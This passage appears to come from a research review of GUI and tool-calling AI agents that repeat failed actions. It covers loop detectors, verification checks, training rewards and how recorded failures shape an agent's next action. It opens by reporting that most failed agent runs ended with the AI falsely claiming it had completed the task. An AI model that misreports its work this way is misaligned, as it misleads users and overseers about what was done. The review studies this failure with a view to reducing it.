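These agents fail mainly by claiming success on tasks they haven't completed, rather than by looping. In the full system at 100 steps, 86.2% of Gemini's failed tasks and 91.9% of Sonnet's ended with such a claim. Loops occurred in 16.2% of Gemini's failures. Because Gemini's two shares add up to more than 100%, at least a few of its runs must have looped and then ended in a false claim.

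Escaping a loop can lead to a false claim. If the agent in the letter run got past the greyed-out button by saving a copy, it would probably report that it had finished, even though the margin was still 2 cm. The run would then count as a false claim instead of a loop, and the success rate wouldn't change.

The share of failures in which agents falsely claimed completion rose with the step limit. Gemini did so in 13.7% of its failures at 15 steps, 52.6% at 50 and 86.2% at 100. At low limits, most failing agents ran out of steps before they could claim anything. Lee and Choi found a similar shift in their local models, where a higher limit left fewer runs unfinished but led to more false claims.

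VLAA-GUI tries to prevent false claims of completion with a separate check. The Manager first writes down what the screen should show once the task is complete. When it tries to stop, another call to the model looks for visible evidence that every requirement has been met. In one run, the task was to turn a faint slide number red. The check rejected the first claim because the number was still grey, and the second because the agent hadn't saved the file.

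This check raised Sonnet's success rate at 100 steps by 2.86 points, far more than the Loop Breaker did, but Gemini's success rate at 50 steps was 2.86 points higher without it. Even with the check, most failures at 100 steps ended in a false claim.

### Predicting the effect of each action

The Loop Breaker's counters need at least two useless actions before they react. An agent could notice the problem after one if it knew what the action was supposed to do. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained a phone agent called VeriGUI to make this comparison. At every step, the model writes a thought, a verdict on the previous action, a new action and the effect it expects. If eₙ₋₁ is the effect it expected from the previous action, the verdict is:

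vₙ = SUCCESS if oₙ matches eₙ₋₁, and NO_CHANGE otherwise

After a verdict of NO_CHANGE, the model is supposed to diagnose the error and correct it. In one example, a tap just misses an "Add to Cart" button. The untrained model taps the same spot ten times and fails. VeriGUI detects that no confirmation has appeared, taps 20 pixels higher and succeeds on the second attempt.

In the letter run, such an agent might expect a sign after step 5 that the file was saved. When none appeared, it could start looking for the reason at step 6.

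It is less clear whether VeriGUI would catch the earlier mistake with the margin. At step 4, the agent planned to double-click the margin box but pressed Enter. If the expected effect was that the number in the box would be selected, the closed dialog would reveal the error. But VeriGUI writes the expected effect after the action, so it might predict that Enter would close the dialog, and the verdict would be SUCCESS. The check can reveal a thought–action misalignment only if the expected effect is based on the thought rather than the action.

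### Teaching a model about failures it has never seen

Recordings of people using phones contain few failed actions, so Zhang and colleagues simulated them. They took a screenshot from a recorded task and added a history in which the agent had already tried an action on that screen, with no visible effect. GPT-4o generated the failed actions, which included slightly misplaced taps, wrong types of action and taps on empty space. These simulated failures made up 30% of the training examples, and ordinary steps made up the other 70%.

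VeriGUI first learned to imitate correct responses to these examples, and then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = R_action + 0.5 × R_effect + 0.5 × R_verdict

R_action is 1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one. R_effect measures how closely the expected effect matches a reference description, and counts only if the action is correct. R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 if the model wrongly reports a failure, and −2 if it wrongly reports a success.

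The unequal penalties teach the model to be suspicious. Suppose that it thinks the last action worked with probability p. The expected values of R_verdict are:

SUCCESS: p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

NO_CHANGE: (1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p

SUCCESS has the higher value only when p is above two-thirds, so a model that is 60% sure its tap worked should report that it didn't.

The researchers also used simulated failures to test the models, with cases built from AndroidControl recordings. They measured how often a model repeated the failed action and how often it gave the recorded correct action instead. The table sets these figures beside the models' accuracy on ordinary steps, all in percent:

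| Model | Ordinary steps right | Repeated the failed action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.1 | 11.0 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.2 | 15.0 | 37.0 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 35.5 | 43.3 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.8 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.7 | 13.4 | 45.5 |
| VeriGUI-3B | 46.6 | 24.3 | 51.1 |
| VeriGUI-7B | 51.1 | 15.6 | 52.5 |

A model can avoid repeating a failed action and still not recover. GPT-5.1 repeated the failed action least often, but in about two-thirds of cases it did something else that didn't match the recording. This may have little to do with how it handles failure, because its recovery rate is close to its accuracy on ordinary steps, where it often misplaced its clicks. OS-Atlas-7B did struggle after failures, as its accuracy dropped from 35.5% on ordinary steps to 10.7% after a failed one. VeriGUI's accuracy didn't drop, but it had an advantage because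 the test cases resembled its training examples.

UI-TARS-7B, which had none of this training, repeated itself slightly less often than VeriGUI-7B. The measure may also penalize a model for correcting a near miss. If a tap lands 20 pixels from a button, the model should tap again close by, but a tolerant rule could count that second tap as a repeat of the failed action.

### What made VeriGUI repeat itself less

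To see which part of the training helped, Zhang and colleagues measured the 3B version after each stage:

| Training so far | Ordinary steps right | Repeated the failed action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | 31.2 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Imitation of successful steps only | 42.6 | 30.4 | 29.7 |
| Imitation that included failures | 41.7 | 26.5 | 45.5 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 46.6 | 24.3 | 51.1 |

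Training the model to imitate successful steps made it much more accurate on ordinary steps but no less likely to repeat a failed action. When the training also included failures, the model recovered far more often, which supports the idea that agents handle failed actions badly partly because their training data contains few failures. Repetition fell only modestly, and the finished 3B model still repeated the failed action in almost a quarter of cases.

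Another comparison raises doubts about how much the verdict matters. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct actions gave a repeat rate of 25.5%. Adding the reward for honest verdicts brought it to 25.4%, and adding the reward for expected effects brought it to 24.3%. Recovery improved more, from 44.9% to 48.1% and then 51.1%. The added rewards seem to have helped the model choose a better alternative, but did little to stop it from repeating actions.

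All these tests assume that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. Real mistakes often change it, as when the Enter key closed the dialog in the letter run. A model that has learned to treat an unchanged screen as the sign of failure may not recognise these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say their robustness tests don't cover cases such as unintended page changes and crashes.

VeriGUI-7B was also tested live on AndroidWorld, where failures can take any form. It completed 25.1% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for the model it was built on and 22.7% for UI-S1-7B, the best of the other open models tested there. The lead over UI-S1-7B is only about three tasks. The live evaluation didn't measure loops or include a version trained only on successful steps, so the improvement could come from better accuracy in general.

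Their claim that loops are a major problem in practice rests partly on another benchmark, MemGUI-Bench, which they cite as finding that 72.3% of failures in 1,265 runs were timeouts caused by repeated, ineffective actions. This is far above the 16% to 21% of failed tasks in which Gemini looped under VLAA-GUI. But MemGUI-Bench tests phone agents on tasks that require memory, and its figure counts timeouts rather than loops.

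### Removing the repeated action from the options

Warning an agent that it is stuck works only if the agent can act on the warning. Lee and Choi adapted VLAA-GUI's Loop Breaker for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B by adding a written reflection to the model's input whenever it looped. The model repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of recovery attempts failed. For example, when it was stuck on a switch that wouldn't turn on, its reflection only restated the instruction to turn the switch on. These results don't contradict those for Gemini and Sonnet, because Lee and Choi tested a simplified Loop Breaker on a much weaker model.

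The model could generate other actions while it was stuck in a loop. In one run, it kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, but when the researchers sampled several answers to the same input, one was to type the web address directly. Across the loops they examined, four sampled actions were all different in 47.7% of cases and all the same in only 8.4%.

CANDID makes use of this variety. A script first looks for repeated actions within a window of recent steps, allowing for slightly different coordinates. The model then checks whether the agent is really stuck, so that the system doesn't interrupt useful repetition such as scrolling. If the agent is stuck, the system samples four possible actions and discards any that match the loop or declare the task finished. The model picks from the remaining actions. If none remain, the agent takes its original action.

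When Lee and Choi added only this loop control to Qwen3-VL-8B, its success rate on OSWorld rose from 32.82% to 34.84% at 50 steps and from 33.41% to 35.42% at 100. The larger Qwen model gained 3.49 and 4.26 points, but it also had a rule that let it finish only if all sampled answers agreed, so its gains can't be credited to the loop control alone.

### How much could be luck?

Lee and Choi ran every set-up five times, which makes it possible to see how much the results vary by chance. The standard deviation between runs of the same set-up was between 0.65 and 2.22 points, with an average of about 1.4. For the difference between two single runs, the standard deviation is larger by a factor of √2:

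1.4 × √2 ≈ 2.0

Two runs of the same agent could therefore easily differ by 2 points, and would differ by 4 points in about one in twenty comparisons.

Han and colleagues report one score for each set-up. If their models vary about as much, only two of the six OSWorld differences are larger than chance would readily explain: Gemini's gain of 4.24 points at 50 steps and its loss of 6.15 at 15. Sonnet's gains of 1.43 and 1.44 points and Gemini's gain of 1.82 at 100 steps could be luck. WindowsAgentArena has fewer than half as many tasks, so its scores should vary more. On the same assumption, chance could readily explain differences of up to about 6 points there, which includes the gain of 5.2 at 100 steps but not the gain of 7.8 at 50.

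These are rough limits taken from other models, and several small gains in the same direction are better evidence than one. The results for Gemini at 50 steps are in the same direction on two operating systems. But a single pair of runs can't show whether the Loop Breaker helps Sonnet. The loop control in CANDID has a smaller effect than the one for Gemini at 50 steps, but stronger statistical support. With five runs per condition, Qwen3-VL-8B gains 2.02 points, nearly three times the standard error of that gain.

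### The mistake before the loop

Removing a loop detector shows how much the detector helps, but not why the agent was stuck. For *CUADebug*, an anonymous conference submission, six researchers traced each of 184 failed OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 back to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake.

They traced 110 of the failures to reasoning and control, 36 to misread screens, 25 to badly executed interactions and 13 to the software or the test itself. None of their 29 detailed categories is specifically for loops, though the closest covers inefficient strategies that keep returning to low-value actions. Another covers actions that don't match the agent's stated plan. The letter run would belong there, because the mistake at step 4 came before the loop at steps 7 and 8.

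One of their cases is another attempt to make a slide number red. The agent meant to select the text, but a single click selected the frame around it. The agent then took many formatting steps that had no effect on the number. A loop detector might have stopped some of the later steps, but the agent would still have needed to notice that it had selected the wrong thing.

The researchers also tested whether knowing the original mistake helps. They restarted Claude Sonnet 4.5 at step 51 of runs that had failed after 50 steps:

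| Information given to the agent | Tasks then completed |
|---|---|
| History of the failed run | 12.20% |
| History and an instruction to find the mistake itself | 14.20% |
| Diagnosis by a model | 21.53% |
| Diagnosis by a model with a memory of earlier failures | 25.86% |
| Diagnosis by a person | 29.21% |

Asking the agent to find its own mistake helped very little, while a diagnosis from outside roughly doubled the success rate. Part of that gain may come from the extra descriptions of the screen that agents given a diagnosis also received after each action. A fairer test would give every agent those descriptions and compare a specific diagnosis with a plain instruction to try something else, like the one VLAA-GUI issues in Tier 3.

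## How a recorded failure affects the next action

After a click fails, the harness usually records it in the history included in the model's next input. This record could help the model by showing that the click didn't work, but it could also lead the model to copy the failed command. These two effects are hard to separate in live runs, because each new step changes the history and often the screen as well.

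Some researchers save the complete input at one step of a run, give it to a model and look only at the action it chooses next. This puts every model in the same situation and lets the researchers change one line of the history to see how that affects the action. This method can't show how often agents get into that situation, or whether they would escape it a few steps later.

### Snapshots of agents that are already stuck

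In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested which action models choose next when a web agent has begun to loop. To collect loops, they ran GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B on the WebArena tasks, searched the logs for repeated actions with a script, and checked by hand that the agent, not the website, was at fault. They saved the agent's input at the third repetition, which they consider more than ordinary trial and error, and again at the sixth, then gave these inputs to other models.

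In one snapshot, the agent is looking for an order from April 2023. It plans to go to page 2 of the order history, then back to page 1, then to page 2 again, and each time it clicks element 1492, which doesn't exist. The run shows both an action loop and thought–action misalignment, since the agent repeats the same click even though one click can't carry out plans to open different pages.

A judging model, o4-mini, gave each response one of three scores:

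- 0 if the model repeated the action and showed no awareness of the loop
- 1 if it did something else but its thought didn't mention the repetition
- 2 if it recognised the repetition and did something else

For the order search, the paper shows two responses that both click element 1488. One scores 2 because its thought mentions that the earlier clicks did nothing. The other scores 1 because its thought mentions only going to page 1, so the model may have left the loop by chance. It is unclear how the scale would score a response that recognizes the loop in its thought but repeats the action anyway.

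Among the models that completed the test, the share of responses scoring 0 ranged from 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.591 for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper calls this share the hallucination rate, although a score of 0 here means only that the model continued the loop. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a slightly lower rate, 0.213, but didn't complete the test because some snapshots were too long for it.

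The paper doesn't list how many responses scored 1 and how many scored 2, but the published figures are enough to work it out. Let r be the share scoring 0, c the share scoring 1 and k the share scoring 2. The paper's average score U runs from 0 to 1, so a score of 1 apparently counts as one half:

r + c + k = 1 and U = c/2 + k, so c = 2(1 − r − U)

For GPT-4o, r is 0.345 and U is 0.572, which makes c about 0.17. The same calculation gives these percentages for six of the models:

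| Model | Repeated the action | Changed it without noticing the loop | Noticed the loop and changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7 | 5.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2 | 11.2 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5 | 10.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.5 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5 | 12.4 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 2.8 | 38.1 |

When a model left the loop, it usually recognised in its thought that it was repeating itself. GPT-4o did so least consistently, with about a quarter of its escapes scoring only 1.

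The judge agreed with human labels on 75.6% of 160 sampled responses. The sample covered all the kinds of error in MIRAGE-Bench, not only loops, so the judge's accuracy on loops could be higher or lower. I expect a repeated command to be easier to judge than awareness in a thought, so the first column of the table is probably more reliable than the other two. Even so, the differences among the three models in the low thirties are too small to rank them.

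The published rates also combine the third and sixth repetitions, so they don't show whether a longer loop is harder to leave. The agents read each page as text and clicked elements by number, so they never had to find anything in a screenshot.

### Newer tests with screenshots

All the models in MIRAGE-Bench date from 2024 and 2025. Some newer tests use screenshots, but they ask slightly different questions.

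The closest evidence comes from the simulated failures that Zhang and colleagues built for VeriGUI, in which UI-TARS-7B, a 2025 model, repeated the failed action in 13.4% of cases. This rate is well below those in MIRAGE-Bench, but the VeriGUI cases are easier to escape. Their simulated history shows only one earlier attempt, whereas the agents in MIRAGE-Bench had already failed at least three times. Because every VeriGUI case includes the record of the failure, we can't tell from the repeat rate alone whether the record made a repeat more or less likely.

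In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took mistakes from real desktop runs. Experts found the step where each run first went wrong and corrected any unrelated earlier errors. The researchers then replayed the run up to the mistake and one, three or five steps beyond it, converted the history into the tested agent's format, and let that agent take over.

Right after taking over, GPT-5.1 detected that something had gone wrong in 33.9% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-Plus did so in 65.4%. But detecting a mistake isn't enough to fix it. When GPT-5.1 planned the actions and a separate model located the click targets, its detection rate hardly changed (34.6%), but success one step after the mistake rose from 16.5% to 44.2%.

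Success fell as the replay went further past the mistake, from 16.5% at one step to 11.2% at five for GPT-5.1 and from 46.1% to 33.5% for Qwen3-VL-Plus. Bu and colleagues suggest that the software's state moves further from the goal and that the faulty history misleads the agent. Their test can't separate these effects because the screen and the history change together.

### Measuring what the record does

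To isolate the effect of a recorded failure, researchers have to test the same decision with and without that record. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan tested six models this way in August 2026, with text-based tool calls in a simulated office and with short Python programs. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Each test case starts from a correct call and breaks it in a fixed way, for example by writing "find_contacts" where the tool is called "find_contact". Let a be the broken call and C everything the model receives before the attempt. Gumaan measured how probable a was given C, then added the call and its error message to the history and measured again. The corrective gain is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

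G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, error))

The record makes the agent less likely to repeat the failed call if G is positive, and more likely if G is negative.

For tool calls, G was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.38. It was negative in at least 90% of individual cases for every model, so a few extreme cases can't explain the result.

These figures are in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Allowing for the length of the calls, the average is −1.03 nats per token, and the exponential function converts this back into a ratio:

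e^1.03 ≈ 2.8

On average, then, each token of the failed call became 2.8 times as probable. Gumaan calls this a factor of 2.8 in the odds, but odds are p/(1 − p), and they grow by about the same factor as p only when p is small. If a token's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.84, the probability grows by a factor of 2.8 and the odds by a factor of about 12.

An increase of 17.38 nats for a whole call makes that call about 35 million times as likely. A call with a starting probability of one in 100 billion would still appear only about once in 3,000 attempts, so Gumaan reports two measures that are easier to interpret.

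The first comparison covers four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Because the model could also write something outside the four, this share is not the chance that an agent would write the failed call.

The second measure is how often the model would reproduce the failed call exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. On average, this rose from 0% to 19%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated it in 3% of cases, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B never did.

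### Is it the wording of the call or the meaning of the error?

The record adds two things to the history at once, the text of the failed call and the information that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan also measured the probability after a neutral reply that acknowledges the call without saying whether it worked. The copying term is the effect of having the call in the history with that neutral reply:

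copying = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral)) − log P(a | C)

The meaning term is the further effect of replacing the neutral reply with the error:

meaning = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, error)) − log P(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral))

When the two are added, the probability after the neutral reply cancels out:

copying + meaning = log P(a | C ⊕ (a, error)) − log P(a | C) = −G

For the smallest model, the copying term was 21.69 nats and the meaning term was 2.23, for a total of 23.92. On average across the six models, copying accounted for about 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%.

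The meaning term would have been strongly negative if the models had used the error message as intended. For tool calls it was slightly positive, perhaps because the error messages mention the tool and its arguments again. For the Python programs it was slightly negative, so the error pushed the models away from the faulty program, but far too weakly to outweigh the copying.

On the two models that Gumaan tested with different error messages, neither a very short message nor a long one with a corrective hint clearly changed the probability of repeating the failed call. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the error message raised the call's log-probability by 0.71 nats. Compared with a single failure, two failures of the same call raised it by 3.33 nats, and three raised it by 4.03.

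Recording a failed call also made the correct call more likely, by 4.30 nats on average, because copying raises the probability of similar calls and the correct one often differs from the failed one by a single name or value. But the failed call's log-probability rose by about 13 nats more than the correct call's.

Gumaan also tested a history that recorded the failure of a different wrong call. The log-probability of the original wrong call was 13.7 nats lower than when the history contained that call. Most of the effect therefore depends on which call is in the history.

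### Copying in language models

Gumaan connects this to earlier research on repetition. By Gumaan's account, Xu and colleagues showed in 2022 that each time a sentence appears in a text, a language model becomes more likely to produce it again. In the same year, Olsson and colleagues described a possible mechanism: induction heads, parts of the model that match the latest text to an earlier passage and copy what came next.

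In the example above, the history contains the incorrect name "find_contacts", while the list of tools in the prompt contains the correct name, "find_contact". Once the model has written "find_contact", copying from the history would add an "s", whereas copying from the tool list would add the opening bracket that the correct call needs.

Models can also favour a frequent action when nothing in the history is marked as an error. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports tests of this on choices with uncertain rewards, using constructed histories of 2 to 10 steps. The models often picked the most frequent action even when the history also contained a better one. Reinforcement learning reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

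GUI agents normally write a thought before each action, so it matters whether reasoning helps after a recorded failure. Gumaan's instructions for the tool tests allowed only a single tool call as output, so the models had no room to reflect on the failure first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that reflection would matter. In its experiments, models kept a running total over many turns, looking up each number in a list. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into the history, the less accurate later turns became. Larger models were not more resistant, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

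That task was arithmetic, and the inserted errors were not repeated actions, so the result may not carry over to loops. An agent can also copy its earlier thoughts. In the MIRAGE-Bench order search where the agent got stuck, its thoughts at the second and fourth steps are almost identical in wording.

### Four ways to handle the failed call

If the text of the failed call does most of the damage, a harness could keep the error and leave the call out. Gumaan tested this and three other remedies:

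- **Description:** the harness replaces the call with a short note, for example that an attempt to create an event failed because an argument had the wrong format.
- **Ban:** the history stays the same, but the harness prevents the model from writing a failed call again.
- **Instruction:** the prompt asks the model not to repeat a call that has failed.
- **Deletion:** the harness removes the attempt and its error message completely.

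The harness bans the model from repeating a failed call by setting the probability of the call's last token to zero once the model has written everything before it. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which often starts the same way.

On the frozen histories, replacing the failed call with a description lowered the log-probability of a repeat by 13.22 nats, which removed 76% of the harm. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well on the two models that received both versions, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from explaining the failure. The instruction had no measurable effect (+0.07 nats). Gumaan attributes this to the difficulty of prohibiting something by naming it, but that doesn't fit well because the instruction in the paper's appendix doesn't name the failed call.

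Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard history | 10 | 31% | 7 |
| Instruction | 14 | 24% | 4 |
| Description | 8 | 16% | 2 |
| Ban | 10 | 8% | 3 |
| Description and ban | 8 | 7% | 1 |
| Deletion | 8 | 80% | 16 |

The ban clearly reduced repetition. The description probably did too, but with so few tasks, chance could explain its result. Neither helped the agent solve more tasks. (One passage in the paper says that the description raised task success, but the paper's own table shows a fall from 10 tasks to 8.)

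Unlike the others, the instruction led to four more solved tasks without clearly reducing repetition. Gumaan offers no firm explanation, and I don't see an obvious one either.

The repetition figure also makes the ban look more effective than it is. In one run, the agent kept making the same malformed attempt to write a file. With the ban in place, it added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument. Each version counted as a different call, but the agent was just as stuck. CANDID's ban for GUI agents is harder to evade this way because it also covers clicks at slightly different coordinates.

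Training may also help a model recover from a recorded failure. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes keeping a failed call and its error message in the history of a training example while training the model only on the recovery that follows. This trains the model to recover with the failed call still in its context, without training it to make that call.

### Why deletion did worst

Deleting the attempt gives the model exactly the same input as before the failure. Gumaan's agents used greedy decoding, so the same input always led to the same call.

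In the run with the malformed file, the agent converted 88 km to miles but failed to save the result. With that failure deleted from its history, it made the same call at each of the four remaining steps. Four of its five failed calls were therefore repeats, which gives the 80% in the table. If the agent had sampled its answers, it would have had some chance of escaping the loop at each step, like the agent without any history described earlier.

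A serious weakness of frozen tests with invented failures is that they can favor a remedy that fails once the agent makes its own mistakes. On the frozen histories alone, deletion would have looked perfect because it restores input C, for which the failed call had a share of only 0.06 and greedy decoding never produced it. But Gumaan had constructed those failed calls, and the models wouldn't have written them. In a live run, the failed call is the one the model chose from that same input.

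The description can fail for a similar reason. It prevents the model from copying the failed call, but the model still has the same goal and tools, and can arrive at the same call again. In the run with the malformed file, the model repeated the call at every remaining step. Gumaan concludes that the input after a failure has to differ from the input before it, but by something other than the failed call.

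### Leaving out mistakes when the screen has changed

Many mistakes change the screen, so a failed step can still affect a GUI agent's input even if the harness deletes the step. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can return to an earlier, intact state after going wrong on a desktop. Their paper, *Lost in Recovery*, provides some evidence that leaving out mistakes can help when the screen has changed.

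Agents rarely restored an earlier screen on their own, even with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the researchers explicitly asked them to, the success rate rose by 17.86 points on average. This definition of recovery is narrow because an agent that fixes its mistake without going back counts as a failure. In the letter run, for example, the agent could have reopened the page settings and changed the margin.

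In a further test, Qwen3.5-9B had to restore an earlier screen and then finish the task. Bang and colleagues varied the history it received during the restoration and ran each version three times:

| History during the restoration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restoration attempted | 39.38% |
| All steps, including the mistake | 40.49% |
| Only the steps before the screen to be restored | 44.26% |
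| No history | 40.20% |

Leaving out the faulty steps raised the success rate by 3.77 points compared with keeping them. If the reported spread is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of this difference is about 1.2 points, which would make the effect fairly convincing, although three runs per version is not many.

This doesn't contradict Gumaan's result, because the input was new even without the faulty steps. The agent had a new instruction and an image of the screen it should restore, and the current screen differed from the one on which it had made the mistake. When a click changes nothing, as with the greyed-out "Save" button in the letter run, deleting the faulty step would give the agent the same input again, and it would probably repeat the click.

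### What a test with clicks and screenshots would need

Gumaan's results cover small models, text-based calls and code. The effect on tool calls shrank from 23.92 nats in the smallest of three SmolLM2 models to 13.91 in the largest. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out at a time. Gumaan advises against using the line as a prediction, and it does not show how a current GUI agent would behave.

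Repeating the experiment on screens would take more than replacing the tool calls with clicks. A button of 80 by 30 pixels contains 2,400 possible click positions. An agent could click it ten times without ever repeating the same coordinates, so the probability of one exact command says little. The test should measure the probability of clicking anywhere in the button's area B:

P(click in B) = sum of P(click at x, y) over all points (x, y) in B

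The corrective gain would then be the difference in the logarithm of this probability with and without the record. If the agent writes a thought first, the probability of the click depends on that thought, and there are too many possible thoughts to sum over. The researchers would have to estimate the probability by sampling complete responses and counting how many end with a click on the button. With 200 samples and a true rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points.

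The neutral reply is harder to reproduce because a dead button usually produces no error message, and the only sign of failure is that the screen looks the same after the click. One solution would be to replace the earlier screenshot in the neutral version with an unrelated one of the same size. This would prevent the model from comparing the screen before and after the click, while keeping the amount of image data the same, since that could also affect the model.

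The failures used in a test should include several kinds of mistake. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) has a prompt for inventing plausible actions that leave the screen unchanged, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, clicking a field's label or typing before selecting the field. Invented mistakes are useful, but the poor result from deletion shows why a test also needs mistakes from the model's own runs. Corrected near misses would need separate scoring so that they don't count as repeats.

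The researchers would also have to confirm that the action failed. *ProBench* (2025) describes agents that click a search box repeatedly because the screen looks nearly the same once the box is selected. The first click worked, and the agents should have started typing. A change can also be invisible on screen, for example in a settings file. Bang and colleagues check for such changes by replaying the remaining steps of a successful run to see whether they still complete the task. The researchers could do the same with recorded failures before treating an unchanged screenshot as proof that nothing happened.

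## Loops when the history is kept whole or summarised

Most of Gumaan's tests looked at a single next action, and the live runs covered only 24 short tasks. *DeLoop*, which Tianle Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, covers far more whole runs and measures how often they contain loops when the agent has its full history and when it has only a summary. The study uses text-based tool calls, not screens. Most of its results come from CodeGym, a collection of programming puzzles turned into small interactive worlds. In one, the agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid by calling functions that find a server or mark it as visited, then calls Done to submit its answer. The main model, Qwen3-8B from 2025, had up to 30 rounds for each of 300 test tasks.

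### Same call, same result

The rule that Chen and colleagues use for loops, the same call with the same result, compares a signature for each step:

xₙ = (κ(aₙ), oₙ₊₁)

aₙ is the call and oₙ₊₁ is the result it returned. The function κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. Step n is a looping step if xₙ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, and the loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping step.

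In the server task, the agent searched for an unvisited server from row 3, column 0, and the function returned "3,0". After some other work, it made the same search twice more and got "3,0" both times. These two later searches are looping steps, because the agent hadn't marked that server as visited and the search couldn't return anything else.

This rule flags a loop after just one repeat, whereas OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, waits until the same action has had the same result four times in a row. But the rule doesn't require the repeats to be consecutive, so it would catch an agent that keeps opening and closing the Format menu, which the counters in VLAA-GUI miss. In the letter run, it also sensibly counts the third click on "Save" as a loop, because the same notice stayed on the screen, but not the second, which brought the notice up.

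But the results have to match byte for byte, and two screenshots rarely do. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* reports that a blinking cursor, a clock and background indicators change less than 0.05% of the pixels per second on a clean Ubuntu desktop. Its detector, built to catch pop-ups planted by an attacker, therefore ignores changes of up to 0.2%, which is 4,147 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen. A digit in a form might cover 150 pixels, so a loop detector with this threshold would miss a margin changing from 2 to 3 cm. A large animation could also exceed the threshold on every step and hide a real loop.

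The Android loop detector in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compares the interface elements the phone reports, rather than pixels, and masks the text of clocks. This would still register the changed digit, but only in apps that report their contents properly. The rule also needs some tolerance when comparing actions, like the tolerance for click positions that Lee and Choi used.

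### What happens when the harness summarises

In the summarised runs, the harness waits until the history exceeds 4,096 tokens. It then keeps the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and has the same model write a summary of everything in between. The prompt asks for exact values, results and the actions already taken. The table gives Qwen3-8B's results:

| History | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
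|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summarised at 4,096 tokens | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summarised at 2,048 tokens | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Cut off at 4,096 tokens, no summary | 65.3% | 18.0% |

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the loop rate was 51.0%. All these limits are small for GUI agents, since 4,096 tokens would hold only two to four screenshots by Anthropic's estimate.

Asking for a better list of past actions didn't bring looping close to the 29.0% rate seen with the full history. With summaries that included a trace of every call, 52.0% of runs looped, and with a ledger of the actions tried so far, 62.7% did. Chen and colleagues ran most of these variants once, so the difference between these two rates may mean little.

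In 25.2% of the summarised runs, the agent repeated at least one call that was still in its input word for word. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. Together these make up the 57.3% of summarised runs that looped. The 25.2% is close to the loop rate with the full history, so the extra loops in the summarised runs come from calls the agent could no longer see in full.

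Some of those extra loops may be reasonable. If the summary drops a value the agent has already looked up, looking it up again adds nothing to the log but gives the model information it no longer has. The summary causes this repetition, so it is not an action loop in the sense used here. The 25.2% is therefore the better estimate of how often the agent ignored information in its context, and it is already high.

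The effect of summarising also varies between models. It raised the loop rate from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B, but barely changed it for Llama-3.1-8B (from 44.0% to 43.7%).

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the increase in looping depends on which runs are compared. Chen and colleagues report a 2.9-fold rise, from 21.3% of all full-history runs to 61.9% of the runs in which summarising took place. But only long runs trigger a summary, and long runs loop more anyway. When both methods are compared on the same 139 tasks, the rate rises 1.9-fold, from 33.1% to 61.9%. Even this comparison probably favours the full history, because looping lengthens a run, making it more likely to trigger a summary and enter the sample. Over all 300 tasks, including those too short for a summary, the rate rose 1.6-fold, from 21.3% to 34.3%.

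Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, made a cleaner comparison by starting runs with and without a summary from the same point. They tested MiniMax-M3, a model from June 2026, on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps through text commands. At 590 points where the harness had written a summary, they restored the state of the apps and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the recent history intact or the summary in its place. With the summary, the first action was blocked or caused an error about 11 more times per 100 continuations than with the history intact. Repeated calls rose by only 3 per 100 on the first action, but by more from the second action on. Task difficulty can't explain these differences, because the tasks and starting states were the same.

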